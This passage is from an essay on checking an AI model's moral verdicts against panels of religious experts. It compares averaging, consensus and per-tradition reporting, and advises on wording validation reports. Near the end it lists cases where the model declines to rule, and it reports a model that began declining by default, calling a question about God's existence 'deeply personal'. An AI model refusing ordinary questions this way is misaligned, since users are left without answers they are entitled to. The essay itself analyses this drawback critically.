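Alasdair MacIntyre argued that philosophers have no neutral position from which to settle the matter by reason alone, as a realist might hope. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, his book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) examines how traditions shape judgments about truth and falsity. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes, MacIntyre says that standards of rational justification emerge from a tradition's own history and are vindicated there by remedying the defects of earlier standards.

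The neighbour's loan illustrates this. Medieval Catholic authorities condemned interest much as most Muslim jurists do now. Later theologians, arguing from distinctions within their own tradition, gradually accepted that a lender could charge for a loss the loan caused him or for a profit he gave up by lending. The Church came to tolerate moderate interest. A jurist who doesn't consider those distinctions authoritative may see the same history as giving in to bankers.

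If MacIntyre is right, a panel of secular ethicists represents one more tradition, and developers can't use it to judge between the others. He wasn't a relativist, though, because he thought people could sometimes learn a rival tradition from the inside and see that it handles their own tradition's problems better than their own does. Relativists reply that this will work in some cases at best.

MacIntyre's view suggests that challenging a panel with a problem its own tradition has debated is fairer than telling it that its ruling fails a utilitarian test. For example, a utilitarian could ask the jurists why a lender may add $50 when he resells a car part on credit, but not when he lends the money to buy it. Many jurists answer that the seller owned the part and bore the risk of its loss. Someone trained in both traditions would be the best judge of that answer, and is worth hiring even if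 the budget covers only one such person. MacIntyre's account also implies that standards change, so a validation report should give the date on which the experts judged the cases.

### When equally qualified judges disagree

Philosophers debate more generally what you should believe when someone equally informed and capable disagrees with you. Tersman describes Sarah McGrath's principle that your belief isn't knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think she is wrong than to think you are. McGrath applies it to hotly contested questions such as the death penalty and eating meat. The principle is close to conciliationism, the view that you should drop a belief that an equal disputes, or at least become less confident in it. Defenders of steadfastness think you may sometimes keep your confidence.

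Many capable philosophers reject conciliationism, so supporters who follow it should be less sure of it. It also applies only where people disagree, and few people dispute that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children.

Disagreement between equally qualified experts is a reason for a model to be less confident, and this applies most easily within a panel. If four jurists of the same school and similar training forbid a new contract and three permit it, they are equals by any ordinary standard, and a model that returns "forbidden" without qualification is overconfident. It is less clear that experts on different panels are equals. The jurist thinks the theologian has overlooked a revelation, and the theologian thinks the same of the jurist. On MacIntyre's view, they don't even share a test of who is well qualified.

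A developer could take the steadfast side and keep the model's default, but would need a reason to prefer that default other than that the crowd workers who supplied the baseline happened to agree with the theologians.

Conciliation also differs from compromise. Suppose one expert is 90% sure the loan is wrong and an equally qualified one is 90% sure it isn't. Someone who gives them equal weight will be 50% confident that the loan is wrong. That is different from being sure that the loan is moderately wrong, which neither expert believes. A score of 0.5 could mean either, so the output has to specify which.

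### Three ways of giving one answer

A general-purpose chatbot has to give some response even when a user names no tradition. Suppose the hospital's experts rate the neighbour's loan from 1 (fine) to 10 (terrible). All seven jurists give it a 9, and all seven theologians give it a 2. Three of the six Sikh experts give it a 2, and the other three give it an 8.

Averaging is the simplest method. In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He had hesitated over the word "average" a moment earlier. The approach has some merit. Altman's point was that the company shouldn't impose his own morals on hundreds of millions of people, and he said ChatGPT allows plenty of things he disagrees with. Fortune (2025)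 reports that he conceded the balance was impossible to get perfectly right.

The first problem is how to weight the three panels. Equal weights give an average of 5.3, while weights that match the hospital's patients (70% Catholic, 25% Sunni and 5% Sikh) give 3.9. If the model labels anything above 5 as wrong, the loan is wrong under equal weights and acceptable under the patient-based weights, even though the experts' scores are the same. Altman spoke of reflecting the user base for now and humanity eventually, and weighting by those two groups would also give different averages.

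Neither figure describes anyone's view, since none of the 20 experts chose a number between 3 and 7. The three psychiatrists' average had the same problem. Averaging also hides the split among the Sikh experts, whose average of 5 looks like mild disapproval. It works for a panel that shares one answer key, as in Galton's ox-weighing contest, where everyone was guessing the same weight. An average across panels with different keys may not estimate anything.

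Taking a majority vote on each question can produce contradictions. Suppose three experts consider two claims: charging for a loan is wrong if the lender takes no risk, and this lender takes no risk. The first expert accepts both claims and condemns the loan. The second accepts only the first claim, the third accepts only the second, and both permit the loan. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but a majority also permits the loan. A model that matched the majority on every question would output both claims and also permit the loan, even though the claims together imply that charging for it is wrong.

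When Carlson pressed him, Altman moved away from averaging and toward giving different groups different answers. Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman replied that users should be free to hold such views and that the AI shouldn't tell them they are wrong. On assisted dying, he imagined answers that vary with each country's law. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the "weighted average" remark alongside warnings from experts and believers that traditions often contradict one another.

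A second method is to report only what every tradition accepts. This resembles the "overlapping consensus" of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people with different religions and philosophies could support the same principles of political justice, each for their own reasons. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions rather than everyday verdicts, and he didn't find his principles by listing existing doctrines and keeping what they had in common.

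Still, there is plenty of common ground to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones. It also cites Hans Küng and others, who find a "global ethic" across the major religions that covers respect for life, fair distribution, truthfulness and the moral equality of men and women. Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have argued for a universal minimal morality.

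This method gives no answer about the neighbour's loan. It could report that all the panels condemn exploiting a borrower, but that agreement may be partly just a matter of wording. A jurist may count any interest as exploitation while a theologian counts only excessive rates, so the report would not show the dispute the user asked about.

The common ground also shrinks as the number of traditions grows. If each added tradition shares four fifths of the verdicts common to the earlier ones, all ten traditions in a set share only 13% of the first one's verdicts (0.8⁹). And if a model warns users only about acts that every tradition condemns, a Muslim who asks about an interest-bearing loan and gets no warning may take that as permission.

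The third method is to report each tradition separately, for example that the jurists forbid the loan, the theologians accept it and the Sikh experts are divided. This is accurate and keeps information that the other two methods discard, but it doesn't provide a decision. The couple who disagree about borrowing still have to settle the question, and a hospital that needs one policy on hidden diagnoses still has to choose it. The answer also gets longer with each panel and leaves out anyone whose tradition has no panel. Keane's objection applies too, because listing verdicts makes every tradition look like a set of rules.

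When a model advises individuals, reporting each group's verdict separately loses the least information. The verdicts that the groups share are better suited to behaviour that has to be the same for everyone, such as refusing to help a user steal a widow's savings. If an institution needs a single answer on a contested question, someone with the authority to decide should choose it openly and take responsibility for it. Whoever sets the weights for an average also chooses the answer, but it is much harder to see who made that choice.

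### Wording the validation report

The model's original output was "it's okay". On the evidence from the hospital's panels, the report could restate it like this:

All seven Sunni jurists condemned a fixed charge on a neighbour's debt, all seven Catholic theologians accepted it, and the six Sikh experts split three to three. All the experts assumed that the debt does not grow if the neighbour pays late. The jurists object to a fixed charge whatever the rate.

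Even if all seven Sunni jurists on a panel forbid the loan, "Islam forbids this" would claim too much. If only 65% of Sunni jurists forbade it, seven chosen at random would still all forbid it about one time in 20, and the organisers didn't choose this panel at random. The report should define "divided" in advance, for example as at least two dissenters out of seven. It should also distinguish a panel whose members disagree from one whose members all say that their tradition is divided.

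Those sentences describe what the experts said about one case. Most users will ask about cases that no panel has seen, where the model can only predict what experts would say. Suppose its answers to questions that name Sunni law matched the jurists' answer key on 41 of 48 cases. The output for a new loan might then read "Sunni jurists would probably forbid this", with the 85% match given in the documentation. The 95% interval for that rate is about 73% to 93%, and it applies only to cases like those in the test. A report that mixes the experts' findings with the model's predictions makes the predictions look better supported than they are.

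The model should decline to give a verdict in some situations:

- **No qualified panel has tested it on that tradition.** It can still describe published teachings and name the source.
- **The experts said their tradition wouldn't settle the question this way.** The Buddhist teacher who wants to know who is asking is an example.
- **The answer depends on a missing fact.** The model should ask for the fact. If it can't, it should give both conditional answers.
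- **Its verdict changes with the wording, format or language.** An unstable answer isn't evidence of any group's view.
- **The panels conflict and the user hasn't named a tradition.** The model should withhold a single verdict but report the positions.

Declining to answer has drawbacks that the report should show. If a model answers 30 of 48 cases and gets 29 right, it scores 97% on the cases it answered but only 60% on the whole set. The 18 it declined are probably the contested cases the hospital wanted help with. A model can also start declining by default, like the one that responded to a question about God's existence by calling it deeply personal.

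The same figures determine which uses the evidence supports. If the model's answers about Sunni law match the jurists' answers about as well as the jurists' answers match one another, a doctor could use the model to prepare for a conversation with a Muslim family and to learn which questions to ask the hospital's imam. The hospital could also use it to flag cases on which the panels tend to disagree, so that a person reviews them. Missing such a case is worse than flagging one unnecessarily, so the report should give the share of disagreements that the model flagged.

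The same scores don't support letting the model rule on what a particular patient must do. They also don't support using its neutral verdicts to screen staff or to label training data for another model. A jurist would ask about the patient's circumstances before ruling, and the test cases included only the details the organisers wrote down. Screening staff or labelling data would apply one panel's standards to people who never chose them. A bank that wants to offer the neighbour's loan in Morocco can use the model to learn that Maliki jurists will probably object, but it still needs a jurist to approve whatever it offers instead.
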